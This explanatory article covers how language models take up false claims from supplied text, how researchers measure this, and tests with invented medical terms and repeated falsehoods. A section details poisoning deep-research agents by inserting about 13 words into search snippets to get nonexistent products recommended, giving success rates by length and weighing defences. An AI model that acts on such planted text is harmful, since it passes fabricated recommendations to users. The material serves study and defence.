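# Whether language models adopt new false claims from short supplied text

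## What does it mean for a language model to adopt a false claim?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model works partly from text it is given, such as a question, a pasted article or search results, and some of that text is false. A model adopts a false claim when it acts as though the claim were true, and it can do so to a greater or lesser degree. An assistant that answers "the article you pasted recommends this" has adopted the claim to a much lesser degree than one that bases a plan on the recommendation and then defends it when the user expresses doubt.

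### Stored knowledge and supplied text

A model's answer draws on two sources. One is its stored knowledge, which sits in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the program turns input into output. Developers set these numbers during training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, as Anthropic's *Glossary* explains. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for lay users, describes the facts a model can recite as a side effect of learning to predict text. Research papers call this stored knowledge "parametric knowledge" because weights are also called parameters.

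The other source is the supplied text, or context, which is everything the model reads while it answers. The same lesson gives a limit of a million tokens for Anthropic's flagship models (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Anthropic's *Context windows* counts the model's own response as part of the context too. Once a model has repeated a false claim, its own sentence therefore becomes part of the text from which it writes the next one.

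Reading a passage leaves the weights as they were. During training, software measures how badly the model predicted the real next word (the "loss") and then nudges each weight in the direction that would have made the loss smaller:

new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the nudge. When someone uses the finished model, it still computes predictions, but no software computes a loss or nudges the weights. The supplied text affects the answer because the model calculates each prediction from the words in the context. Different words produce different intermediate values, called activations, which lead to a different output word. The activations do not outlast the task, and in a new conversation the model answers from the same weights as before.

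In *In-Place Test-Time Training*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe this "train then deploy" arrangement as standard but limiting. In their alternative, the model runs a version of the update above while it reads, adjusting one matrix inside certain layers after each chunk of input (512 to 1,024 tokens worked best). *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) surveys such methods, and *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) explores a more radical one, in which a model edits its own weights. These are still research methods, but they make reading partly a form of training, so a false passage could in principle have a lasting effect on the model.

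For some purposes, a language model can use a claim better after reading it in context than after being trained on it. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave invented facts to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash either by placing them in the context or by finetuning (further training on a smaller set of texts). One set of facts introduced fictional celebrities by name and then described them, and the model had to supply the name when given the description. With the facts in the context, it scored close to the maximum. After plain finetuning, it scored near zero. The gap was smaller for nonsense statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and it almost disappeared when the model had to work out everything about a category from a single fact. A claim in the context doesn't change the model's weights,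 but it can be fully available for reasoning as long as it stays there.

### How a false claim reaches the context

The most direct way for a false claim to reach a model is through the user's message, even if the user only implies it. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks when the Eiffel Tower moved to Berlin, a question that assumes the tower moved.

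A system prompt is a block of instructions and background that the company behind an assistant places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Attached documents contain text by third parties, which the user may have skimmed or not read at all. Search results add pages that neither the user nor the company chose. They arrive through retrieval, in which software fetches documents or web pages and places them in the context before the model answers. Many assistants now decide when to search, and Anthropic tells users that Claude searches more readily at higher effort settings. Searching more usually gives a better answer, but it also adds more text by strangers to the context.

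Conversation memory is the route that looks most like learning. In Anthropic's example, a user mentions a preference and Claude writes a note. Two days later, software inserts the note into a new conversation before the user's first message. A false claim in such a note could reappear for as long as the note exists, even though the model's weights don't change. Long conversations carry a related risk. When the context fills up, the application asks the model for a summary and discards the original, and the summary could easily omit where a claim came from.

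### Novel and contradicting claims

A false claim can be contradicting or novel. A contradicting claim conflicts with an answer stored in the model's weights. Du and colleagues' running example is "The capital of France is London", which conflicts with an answer that practically every model has stored. A novel claim is one about which the model has no stored answer. For example, the claim that bixonimania is a real disease was novel when researchers invented the disease. Chatbots later presented it as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Claims about events after a model's training data ends are also novel, whether or not the events happened.

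The two kinds of claim lead to different mistakes. A model that accepts London as the capital of France replaces a correct answer with a false one. A model that accepts bixonimania had no correct answer to replace, and its best response would have been that it had no information about such a disease. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) uses this difference by comparing texts that agree with or contradict stored knowledge with imaginary texts, where stored knowledge should neither help nor interfere.

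False claims also differ in how strongly they contradict what a model has learned. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, sorted the false claims in their experiments by plausibility. "Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in Jan 2025" describes an event later than the model's training data, so nothing in that data contradicted it. A false report that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 contradicted news in the training data, but nothing more basic. The claim that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane sounds plausible to non-experts but not to experts. An inverse cube law of gravity contradicts elementary physics.

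The line between novel and contradicting claims is not perfectly clear. One of the after-cutoff claims in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) is that CERN announced a "chrono force" in March 2026 that acts only on very fast particles. No model trained earlier could have a stored answer about that announcement, but a model that knows some physics has good reason to doubt it. "Novel" therefore means that the model lacks a specific answer, though it may still know plenty that bears on the question. A model that lacks an answer also won't necessarily reply cautiously. *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (2024) found that several models of that time, asked about material they had probably never seen, replied as confidently as if they had.

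### Five degrees of adoption

Suppose a short article in the context states that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C). The usual figure is 350°F (about 175°C), so this is a contradicting claim, and a harmless one unless someone minds a burnt sponge. Slocum and colleagues used it in their experiments. A model can take it up to any of five degrees:

1. It repeats the claim with attribution. Asked about oven temperature, it replies that the article gives 450°F.
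2. It asserts the claim as fact. It replies that cakes bake at 450°F and mentions no source.
3. It uses the claim in further reasoning. Asked to write the software for a smart oven, it sets the cake programme to 450°F.
4. It keeps the claim under challenge. The user objects that every cookbook gives a lower figure, and the model stands by 450°F.
5. It represents the claim internally as true. The activations that the claim produces look like those that true statements produce.

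Attributing a false claim to its source is easy to confuse with asserting it, because both answers contain the same number, but separating the two makes a large difference to the count. Sutradhar and Roger placed false statements in a labelled field of the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and collected eight responses for each of 80 statements. The unmodified model went along with the false statement in 30% of all responses, but it did so without naming the prompt as its source in only 8% of all responses. They treat attribution as a failure because they want the model to take the planted fact for its own knowledge. For a reader who wants to avoid misinformation, attribution is a safeguard because it shows what to check. They also found that extra training made the model name its source less often, except for events after its training data ended, which it still attributed to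 the context. A model may therefore have less reason to object to a novel claim, but be more likely to say where the claim came from.

A model that uses a claim in further reasoning is doing more than repeating it. The smart oven is a fairly easy test of this. In a harder one, also from Slocum and colleagues, the model has to give a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. The question doesn't mention baking temperatures, but hotter ovens wear out differently, so a model that has absorbed the claim should give a different estimate.

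Challenges vary in strength. Sutradhar and Roger ask the model whether it is sure and then insist that authoritative sources disagree. Slocum and colleagues have a second model argue against the claim for four turns. A model that drops the 450°F figure under this pressure may be returning to what it has stored, or it may be following the most recent text, since the objection is itself supplied text.

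To test whether a model internally represents a claim as true, researchers commonly train a probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones by the model's activations, and then check how it classifies the cake claim. The result applies only to the point at which they run the probe. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, applied such a probe to Google's Gemma 3 as they replayed scripted conversations to it, including one in which the model comes to describe itself as a god. On questions close to the conversation's subject, answers that the probe had classified as factual came to be classified as non-factual, and vice versa. Classifications for basic science questions mostly stayed the same, and a science-fiction story that the prompt clearly presented as a story had a much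 weaker effect. These results are consistent with the model playing a role that the conversation suggests. If so, a model that represents the cake claim as true may do so only until the conversation ends.

The five degrees run from least to most demanding, but a model does not have to reach them in order. For example, it can set the smart oven to 450°F and add a comment crediting the article. Slocum and colleagues studied a model that used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, then identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. The model had learned the claim through synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on many generated documents that treat a claim as true. Slocum and colleagues use the term "belief depth" for the last three degrees: how far a claim spreads into related reasoning, how well it survives challenge, and how closely its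 internal representation resembles that of real knowledge.

### When following the text is the right thing to do

People usually want a model to follow the text they give it. Someone who asks for a summary of the cake article wants it to include the article's figure, attributed to the article. A novelist whose fictional world has cakes baked at 450°F wants the model to use that temperature without correcting it. A user who mentions having moved to Lisbon, or pastes in a company's new refund policy, is supplying facts the model could not have learned in training. Retrieval exists to supply such facts, and a model that refused every claim it could not confirm from memory would be useless for news.

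Some tests reward behaviour that others count as gullibility. FaithEval is a benchmark of 4,992 questions, each paired with a passage, and some of the passages contradict common sense, for instance by stating that wood is magnetic. According to *aiXamine* (2025), a model earns the point by answering from the passage. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that models often failed on these passages because they relied on what they already knew, which a test of resistance to misinformation would have marked as correct.

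Whether repeating a false claim from a document is an error depends on the task, and models respond to the task to some extent. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, showed five models a false sentence, such as one that credits a film to the wrong director, followed by a question about it. When told to answer only from the document, the models gave the document's answer almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they still gave it in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The low end shows that a model can set a false sentence aside when the request is clear. The model at the high end usually repeated the false answer despite the explicit instruction, which is an error on any reading of what the user wanted.

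*Task Matters* (2025) similarly finds that the effect of conflicts between supplied text and stored knowledge depends on the task. These conflicts hurt performance little on tasks that require hardly any knowledge, but a lot on tasks that rely on it heavily. The paper concludes that always trusting either source will cause errors on some tasks.

Cases are hardest to judge when the prompt doesn't specify whether the model should answer from the supplied text or from what it already knows. In a common experiment, researchers tell a model that the capital of France is London and then ask, with no further instruction, what the capital of France is. A model that answers "London" may have adopted the false claim, or it may have treated the prompt as a reading exercise and answered correctly.

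## How do researchers measure adoption?

In most experiments on adoption, researchers ask a model the same question with and without the false text and compare the answers. The result depends heavily on which claims they choose and what they count as a changed answer.

### The basic experiment

Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, ran this kind of experiment on three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. It has five steps:

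1. Choose a claim and a question that it answers. One of their passages describes macOS as an operating system developed by the BBC, and the question is who develops macOS. The passage's answer has to differ from the model's own answer (Apple), or nobody could tell which source the model used.
2. Record the no-context baseline by asking the question alone. This needs a separate conversation, because the model's first answer would otherwise become part of the context for the second.
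3. Supply the text. Ho and colleagues gave the model a single passage, with no system prompt and no competing documents, so that they could attribute any change to the passage.
4. Ask again in the same words. Chat software usually picks each word partly at random, so answers can vary for no interesting reason. Ho and colleagues always took the most probable next token. Other researchers collect several answers to each question, as Sutradhar and Roger did.
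5. Score the change. The new answer may match the passage, match the baseline or do neither.

The context-following rate is the share of answers that agree with the passage. Some papers instead report the memorization ratio, which is the share of questions on which the model keeps its stored answer. The two don't have to add up to 100%, because a model can also refuse to answer or give an answer that matches neither.

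The baseline affects the measured adoption rate. Across almost 5,900 false passages, Llama followed the passage 46% of the time, Mistral 54% and Gemma 42%. But Llama had declined to answer 898 of the questions when it saw no passage, so on those it had no stated answer to give up. Leaving out the questions each model had declined lowers the rates to 41% for Llama, 53% for Mistral and 41% for Gemma. Llama therefore accepted the passage on roughly seven in ten of the questions it had declined. Without a baseline, researchers could not separate these cases from the ones in which a model gave up an answer it already had.

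Researchers also use the baseline to select questions, which can make results hard to compare. For their main tests, Ho and colleagues kept only passages that a model had not followed at baseline, which left 248 for Llama, 254 for Mistral and 180 for Gemma. The context-following rate on these sets therefore starts at zero. This selection helps test what makes a model start following false text, but it can't show how often models follow ordinary false text. Each model also answered a different set of questions.

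### Three ways to score an answer

The method that needs the fewest resources is answer matching, in which a program looks for the expected words in the model's answer. A strict program accepts only an exact match, so it would mark "the British Broadcasting Corporation" wrong if the researchers had listed "BBC". *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites earlier work in which exact matching missed many correct answers from language models.

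A looser program counts any answer that contains the expected words as adoption, and this causes a worse problem. Models often name a false answer in order to reject it, as in "Adobe, not the British Broadcasting Corporation". Ho and colleagues ran a check of this kind on answers in which no model had accepted the passage, and it wrongly counted 98% of Llama's answers, 71% of Mistral's and 74% of Gemma's as adoption.

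Another method is to fix the possible answers in advance and read off the probability that the model gives to each. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, showed models a statement and two options, "1. True" and "2. False", and calculated:

support for "true" = p("1") / (p("1") + p("2"))

Researchers can give a model two fixed answers, such as "1" for true and "2" for false, and divide the probability of "1" by the total for both. This leaves no doubt about what an answer means, and it detects small shifts that don't change the model's final choice. However, the calculation ignores the probability of any other answer. If a model gives "1" a probability of 0.06 and "2" a probability of 0.02, the result is 75% support for "true", even though 92% of the probability is on other answers. Fixed answers also leave no room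 to add "according to the article", so this method can't distinguish between a model asserting a claim and attributing it to the article.

When answers are longer than one token, calculating the probability of every possible answer takes a lot of computation, so some researchers look only at the first token. If the true answer is New York and the false one is New Delhi, both may begin with the same token, and the first token's probability is then little help in telling which answer the model is more likely to give.

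The third method is to have a second language model, known as a judge, read the whole answer. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes a typical set-up. GPT-4o received a question, a correct answer, an incorrect answer and a model's response, and was told to act as a teacher grading a quiz and to consider the entire response. Two of the researchers then graded 235 responses, and the judge agreed with one of them on 90% and with the other on 86%.

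Judges can handle paraphrases and retractions, but they make errors of their own. Some favour an answer because of its position in the prompt or because they wrote it themselves, and judges tend to accept too many wrong answers when they have no reference answer. A judge's stored knowledge can also affect its grading. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told thirteen judge models to grade answers against a supplied reference answer, then replaced the reference with a false one. Half the answers matched the reference, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. On science questions with a randomly chosen false reference, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Across judges, much of the drop came from rejecting answers that matched the false reference.

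A judge model that relies on its own knowledge over the reference answer would undercount adoption. If researchers are testing whether a model adopts the claim that London is the capital of France, the judge may mark "London" as a failure because it contradicts the judge's own knowledge. The error would be largest for the most implausible claims, since random false references lowered judges' scores more than plausible ones did (GPT-4o still scored 77.1% with plausible references). Larger models were not consistently better, and neither worked examples nor more detailed instructions solved the problem. Some newer judges did much better. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, and a version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons before answering scored 85.2%, compared with 49.3% for the ordinary version.

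It therefore matters which judge a study uses and whether people have checked its labels. Ho and colleagues used Claude Opus 5. One of the researchers labelled a large sample of answers without seeing the judge's labels, and the two agreed on 99% of the 642 answers that both had labelled. All six disagreements were over answers from Mistral, the model most prone to stating the false fact and then taking it back. The judge's instructions also matter. When Ho and colleagues regraded one set of stored answers with different instructions, Mistral's context-following rate fell from 54% to 51%.

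### How far a text moves the answers

A context-following rate treats every question as a yes-or-no matter. A text that raises the probability of a false answer from 1% to 45% then counts for nothing, because the true answer is still the more probable one. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two scores that use the whole distribution of answers. (Despite the names, they concern only the model's answers. Finding out whether a model's writing persuades people takes trials with human readers.)

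The first is the persuasion score, which measures how far a particular text moves the answers to a particular question:

persuasion score = Σ p(answer | text, question) × ln[ p(answer | text, question) / p(answer | question) ]

The sum runs over all possible answers. The quantity is known in statistics as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and its unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms. Suppose a question has one true and one false answer. Without the text, the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With the text, these become 0.2 and 0.8. Then:

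- True answer: 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.9) ≈ −0.30
- False answer: 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.1) ≈ 1.66
- Persuasion score: about 1.36 nats

A text with no effect scores zero. A weaker text that shifts the probabilities only to 0.6 for the true answer and 0.4 for the false one scores about 0.31 nats, even though the true answer is still more probable.

The score measures the size of a change but not its direction. If a model starts out giving the true and false answers a probability of 0.5 each, a text that raises the true answer to 0.9 and a text that raises the false answer to 0.9 both score about 0.37 nats. This is a serious gap for research on misinformation, because the first text corrects the model and the second misleads it. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) addresses it with a "targeted persuasion score". The researcher names a target answer, and the score is the model's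 distance from the target without the text minus its distance with the text. In the simplest version, this is the rise in the target's probability. If the target is the false answer, a text that raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.8 scores 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1, and a text that lowers its probability has a negative score.

A more elaborate version allows for near misses. If a model rates a film from 0 to 9 and the target is 9, moving from 3 to 7 counts as progress. Nguyen and colleagues showed Qwen-2.5 models nine positive reviews of a film and one negative review, and varied the position of the negative one. By this measure, the negative review had more influence at the beginning or end than in the middle, but this pattern didn't appear in the models' actual ratings. The method needs a list of possible answers, so it doesn't work directly on free-form writing.

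Du and colleagues' second score, the susceptibility score, describes the question instead of the text. It is the average persuasion score over many texts, weighted by how probable each text is:

susceptibility score = Σ p(text) × persuasion score(text, question)

A high score means that the model's answer to this question depends a lot on what it has just read. In the formal definition, the baseline p(answer | question) is the average of the model's answer probabilities over all the texts, which isn't the same as its answer probabilities with no text. Suppose there are only two texts, equally probable. With the first, the model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and with the second, 0.2 and 0.8. The average is 0.55 and 0.45. Against that baseline, the two persuasion scores are about 0.29 and 0.26 nats, and the susceptibility score is about 0.28. If the baseline were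 0.9 and 0.1, the second text would score 1.36 nats. A persuasion score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which baseline the researchers used.

Du and colleagues used the Pythia family of small open models to calculate both scores for 122 kinds of question, such as capitals and official languages, with 600 short texts for each. They checked whether texts that got the model to repeat the supplied answer had higher persuasion scores than texts that left its answer unchanged. The difference was statistically significant for 59% of the kinds when the questions were open, but for only 34% when they were yes-or-no, which the researchers found surprising. The scores are clearly related to adoption, but they aren't a substitute for checking the model's answers.

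### Making claims that a model has never seen

Researchers can test novel claims using events from after the training data ends, but these go out of date as soon as developers release new models. They can also invent the subject of the claim. Dies and colleagues used statements of this kind from *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025), such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

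The names come from a simple program called a Markov chain. It breaks real names into short overlapping groups of letters and counts how often each group follows another:

p(next group | current group) = count(current → next) / count(current → anything)

The program then builds a new name one group at a time, choosing each group according to these probabilities. The new names look real because they have the same letter patterns as real names.

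Some of them turn out to be real names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore screened the list twice, first with a database or a specialised program, and then with a web search. For cities, they removed any name that matched an entry in the GeoNames database, and then any name within a letter or two of a real city that turned up in the search. More than half of the invented cities failed:

| Kind of name | Generated | Left after first check | Left after web search |
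|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 500 | 310 | 219 |
| Countries | 250 | 238 | 138 |
| Drugs | 500 | 315 | 243 |
| Diseases | 200 | 181 | 131 |

They then paired the survivors at random, so that an invented drug treats an invented disease.

Even after this, nobody can guarantee that a name was absent from a model's training data, because most developers don't publish that data and a web search doesn't cover everything a developer might have collected. Dies and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their statements only as intentionally unfamiliar. The problem grows with time, because the datasets are public and later models may have trained on them. The training data for the Pythia models is open, however, so Du and colleagues could search it for their invented people and places and discard any that appeared.

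Even an invented name can suggest an answer. "Norminsk", for example, sounds like a town in Russia. Ho and colleagues found a related problem when they tested passages on subjects about which the models should have had no prior belief. Mistral rejected a passage about Windows 13 on the grounds that the question assumed something untrue. A model with some knowledge of physics might likewise reject the "chrono force". This is another reason to record the no-context baseline, even for invented subjects.

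### Measuring how firmly a model holds an answer

Two stored answers can have the same baseline probability but differ in how easily they change. Dies and colleagues illustrate this with a model that gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also rates "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its answer about Oslo is easier to change, and a baseline question about Oslo alone wouldn't reveal this.

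Their measure, graded belief stability, is based on the model's internal activations. A probe first classifies each statement in a set as true, false or neither. (The invented names supply the training examples for "neither".) The researchers then take a statement P that the probe classifies as true and combine it with every other statement x that it doesn't classify as false, in sentences of the form "Given x, P." A second probe estimates how strongly the model still supports P:

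stability of P = share of statements x for which support for P stays above the threshold

The threshold is the lowest support among the statements that the first probe classified as true. A stability of 0.88 means P keeps enough support alongside 88% of the other statements.

Dies and colleagues tested twelve open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Typical stability was 0.88 for city locations, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for drug uses. How strongly a model supported a statement on its own accounted for less than half of the variation in stability. The same statements also tended to be unusually fragile across models, which suggests that the rest of the variation isn't just noise, although all the models were tested with the same statements and the same kind of probe.

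To test whether the measure predicts behaviour, the researchers paired statements that had almost the same initial support but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true, then expressed doubt three times with remarks such as "Are you sure about that?" On average, support for the model's first answer moved more for the less stable statements in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the effects were small, and in 24 of the 36 the 95% confidence interval included zero. The researchers counted movement in either direction, so a model that became more confident under questioning contributed as much as one that backed down.

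Graded stability therefore adds information that a baseline probability misses, but researchers cannot yet use it to predict which stored answers a false text will overturn, because the challenges expressed doubt without making false claims. The exact values also depend on the choice of probe and on how the researchers estimate conditional support, so comparing the values for two statements is more informative than looking at a single value such as 0.88.

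### Controls

A model's answer may change after it reads a false text for reasons other than the false claim, so one control is to supply irrelevant text. Du and colleagues compared texts that mentioned the subject of the question with texts that didn't. Depending on the model, those that mentioned it were significantly more persuasive for 95% to 100% of the kinds of open question and 83% to 100% of the kinds of yes-or-no question.

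Irrelevant text can have a large effect on whether a model accepts a false passage. Ho and colleagues studied short strings that make a model follow a passage it would otherwise reject, and they tested meaningless strings as a control. With twenty random tokens added after the passage, Llama accepted 29% of the false passages it had resisted, compared with about 6% for Mistral and Gemma. The letter x repeated twenty times changed Llama's answer in 9% of cases. Without this control, a researcher who added a persuasive sentence to a passage could easily credit the sentence with an effect that almost any extra text would have had.

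Researchers can also check for adoption by changing the claim itself. Ho and colleagues did this to test whether their strings made the models follow the passage or simply supplied the answer. They first blanked out the false answer wherever it appeared, which took some care because a passage about Catholicism may also contain the word "Catholic". The models then gave the original false answer only 12% to 15% of the time. When the researchers replaced it with a different false answer, Llama gave the new one 90% of the time, Mistral 74% and Gemma 59%. The answers mostly changed with the passage, as expected if the models are reading the claim from it.

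Researchers also include true passages similar in style and length to the false ones, because a model that rejects every passage would score well on a test that contains only false ones. In Ho and colleagues' test, Llama, Mistral and Gemma all answered correctly on all 26 true passages. With one of the strings added, Llama and Mistral still did so, but Gemma answered correctly on only 16 and produced fragments of the string on the rest. A test with only false passages could have missed that the string sometimes stopped the model from answering coherently instead of changing which claims it accepted. The researchers also included passages about subjects on which the models had no prior belief, and the models accepted 95% to 100% of these without any string.

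Finally, researchers must decide how to score an answer that accepts a claim and then takes it back. Ho and colleagues count an answer only if it conveys the false fact without denying it or giving the true fact instead. Given a passage that credits Adobe Illustrator to the BBC, Llama replied that Adobe develops it but that the BBC was involved at first. The human reader initially counted this as following the passage, then changed the label because the answer to the question was still Adobe. The rule also counts answers that attribute the claim to the document, so a high rate doesn't mean that the models asserted the claims as their own knowledge.

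Researchers can miss a retraction if they ask for a one-word answer. With Ho and colleagues' most effective written instruction to follow the passage, Gemma gave the false answer 99% of the time when they asked for one word, but 81% when it could write freely. In its longer answers, Gemma sometimes added that the claim was incorrect in reality. Models can also retract an answer later in the conversation. When the researchers used an instruction of this kind and then asked the same question again, Llama and Mistral repeated the false answer about four times in five, and Gemma about half the time.

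## How little text is enough?

One invented term in an otherwise ordinary paragraph is often enough for a language model to adopt a false claim. In a 2025 paper in *Communications Medicine*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York gave six models 300 short patient descriptions written by physicians, each containing one made-up disease, symptom or test. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* (2025) lists some of these, including Helkand Disease, "cardiac spiral sign" and a lab test called "serum neurostatin".

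An answer failed if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as real medicine. It passed if it expressed doubt, flagged the detail as possibly wrong or left it out. Many answers went well beyond repeating the term. One model's answer described Helkand Disease as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea and poor absorption of food.

Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) reports that the six models failed in 66% of cases on average. The rates ranged from 53% for GPT-4o to 82.7% for a distilled version of DeepSeek (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one). Lowering the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words less random, made no real difference. This suggests that an explanation of the fictional disease was often the most probable answer, and not just a product of chance.

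In a second round, the researchers added one line of caution to the prompt. It reminded the model that the information might be inaccurate, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. It also told the model to use only clinically validated information and to admit uncertainty instead of speculating. The average failure rate fell to 44%, and GPT-4o's fell to 23%, a large improvement for one line of text. But a model that doubted every unfamiliar term would also pass, so the lower rates alone don't show that the warning made the models better at telling real terms from invented ones.

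Models can also adopt a contradicting claim from a single sentence, and they nearly always did when Jeripity Venkata told them to answer only from the document.

### Thirteen words among the search results

In the clinical test, the models had little to read besides the false claim. When an assistant searches the web, it reads a false sentence alongside thousands of words from other pages. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied this situation in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. Deep-research agents are systems in which language models break a question into many searches, read the results and write a report with citations.

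The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and brunch restaurants, through three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all of which used GPT-4o-mini to write. They simulated the attack with software placed between each system and the search engine. Whenever a chosen page appeared in the results, the software added about 13 words to the short snippet that the system received. These words recommended something that doesn't exist. The real page never changed, and the system received the added words only if the search returned that page. In one case, the added words recommended a nonexistent Mexican restaurant near Austin called Sol Azteca, which Co-STORM's report then described as "highly recommended" alongside several real restaurants.

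| Share of runs, one page altered | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned the altered text | 61% | 76% | 57% |
| Report cited the altered page | 61% | 55% | 34% |
| Report named the invented item | 31% | 37% | 22% |
| Report named it, counting only runs where the search returned the text | 51% | 49% | 38% |

The paper's abstract describes the figures in the last row as the share of reports that cited the planted text. In the detailed results, they are the share that named the invented item, counting only runs in which the altered text reached the system. Across all runs, 22% to 37% of reports named the item, which is still a lot for 13 words. No report named it when the search had not returned the text.

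Zhang and colleagues also varied the length of the addition, using questions about how to cancel a Comcast internet subscription. These are the shares of reports that named the invented item when the search returned the text:

| Words added | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15% | 43% | 25% |
| 13 | 72% | 67% | 50% |
| 18 | 79% | 80% | 38% |
| 21 | 100% | 89% | 50% |
| 26 | 100% | 64% | 50% |
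| 35 | 95% | 91% | 38% |
| 131 | 100% | 76% | 50% |

An eight-word text usually got the page cited but often didn't get the item named. The researchers think such a short text gives the model too little to build a recommendation from. About twenty words, or one sentence, worked roughly as well as 131 words. Results for OmniThink show no clear trend with length, because it first picks the passages most similar to the section it is writing, and a longer text doesn't help if it isn't picked.

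The small differences in this table are probably noise. OmniThink's figures are all multiples of one eighth, so each may rest on only eight runs. With 13 words on the same topic, 41% of Co-STORM's reports named the item in the main experiment, compared with 72% here. But Co-STORM's rise from 15% at eight words to 100% at 21 is too large to dismiss as noise.

The false text could also be a very small share of what the system read. In another test, the researchers added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, which were typically about 1,000 words long. The addition made up 0.5% to 3.9% of all the text retrieved. When the search returned the added text, Co-STORM named the invented item in 53% of reports, STORM in 41% and OmniThink in 30%. With the same number of altered pages but only short snippets to read, the rates were 62%, 52% and 42%, so the extra genuine text reduced the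 effect by only about ten percentage points.

The subject mattered more than the length of the thread. When the search returned the text, every STORM report named an invented roadside-assistance company, but none named an invented cryptocurrency investment. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model treats an unknown cryptocurrency as less credible. They later ran 460 questions about health supplements through Co-STORM, after moderators of a supplement forum reported real attempts at this kind of manipulation. The search returned the altered text for 22% of the questions, and 10% of all reports named an invented compound.

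How far this applies to commercial products is unclear. Testing OpenAI's and Google's deep-research systems would have meant posting false text on the real web, which the researchers considered unethical, so they could only count the systems' citations. Sites built on users' posts, such as Reddit and YouTube, made up 12% of citations from Google's system and 0.4% from OpenAI's, so their exposure could differ greatly. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might be harder to fool.

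### What the defences cost

Zhang and colleagues considered defences at three stages: before the system reads a page, while it reads, and after it has written the report.

The simplest defense was to block eight large sites that host users' posts. This stops the attack on those sites but also removes the genuine advice there. Co-STORM then read 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, because it didn't search again to replace the blocked pages. A judge model's average score for the reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The abstract's claim that blocking "degrades the quality" of reports is strong for a drop of 0.04 points. The researchers argue that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes and would barely change if first-hand experience were lost. They may be right, but then it's unknown how much blocking harms the reports. Blocking also misses smaller forums and any other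 editable site that isn't on the list.

Another option is to have a language model check each search result for signs of manipulation. This would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11% if it covered only users' posts, and by 33% to 61% if it covered every page. The researchers estimated these increases but did not report a detection rate.

Three automatic detectors that look for unnatural text scored between 0.62 and 0.68, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The planted text was more fluent than ordinary forum posts, so a filter that removes odd-looking text would have discarded real users' posts and kept the advertisement.

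The last defence compares the finished report with a clean one. The manipulated reports closely resembled the clean reports for the same questions, more closely than clean reports on the same topic resembled each other. This comparison makes the attack look harder to detect, because reports that answer different questions tend to differ more. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a fairer baseline. Even so, a single added recommendation changes very little of a long report, and a real user has no clean copy to compare it with.

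### Saying it again

A user can also supply more text by repeating a claim. Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested this in a 2026 paper in *Scientific Reports*. They gave seven models 100 false statements, such as "A square has five sides", and repeated each one 50 times in the same conversation. Most of the models resisted these contradicting claims well. According to ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet affirmed a false statement on 0.08% of turns, about four in 5,000. GPT-3.5 had the highest rate, at 12.3%.

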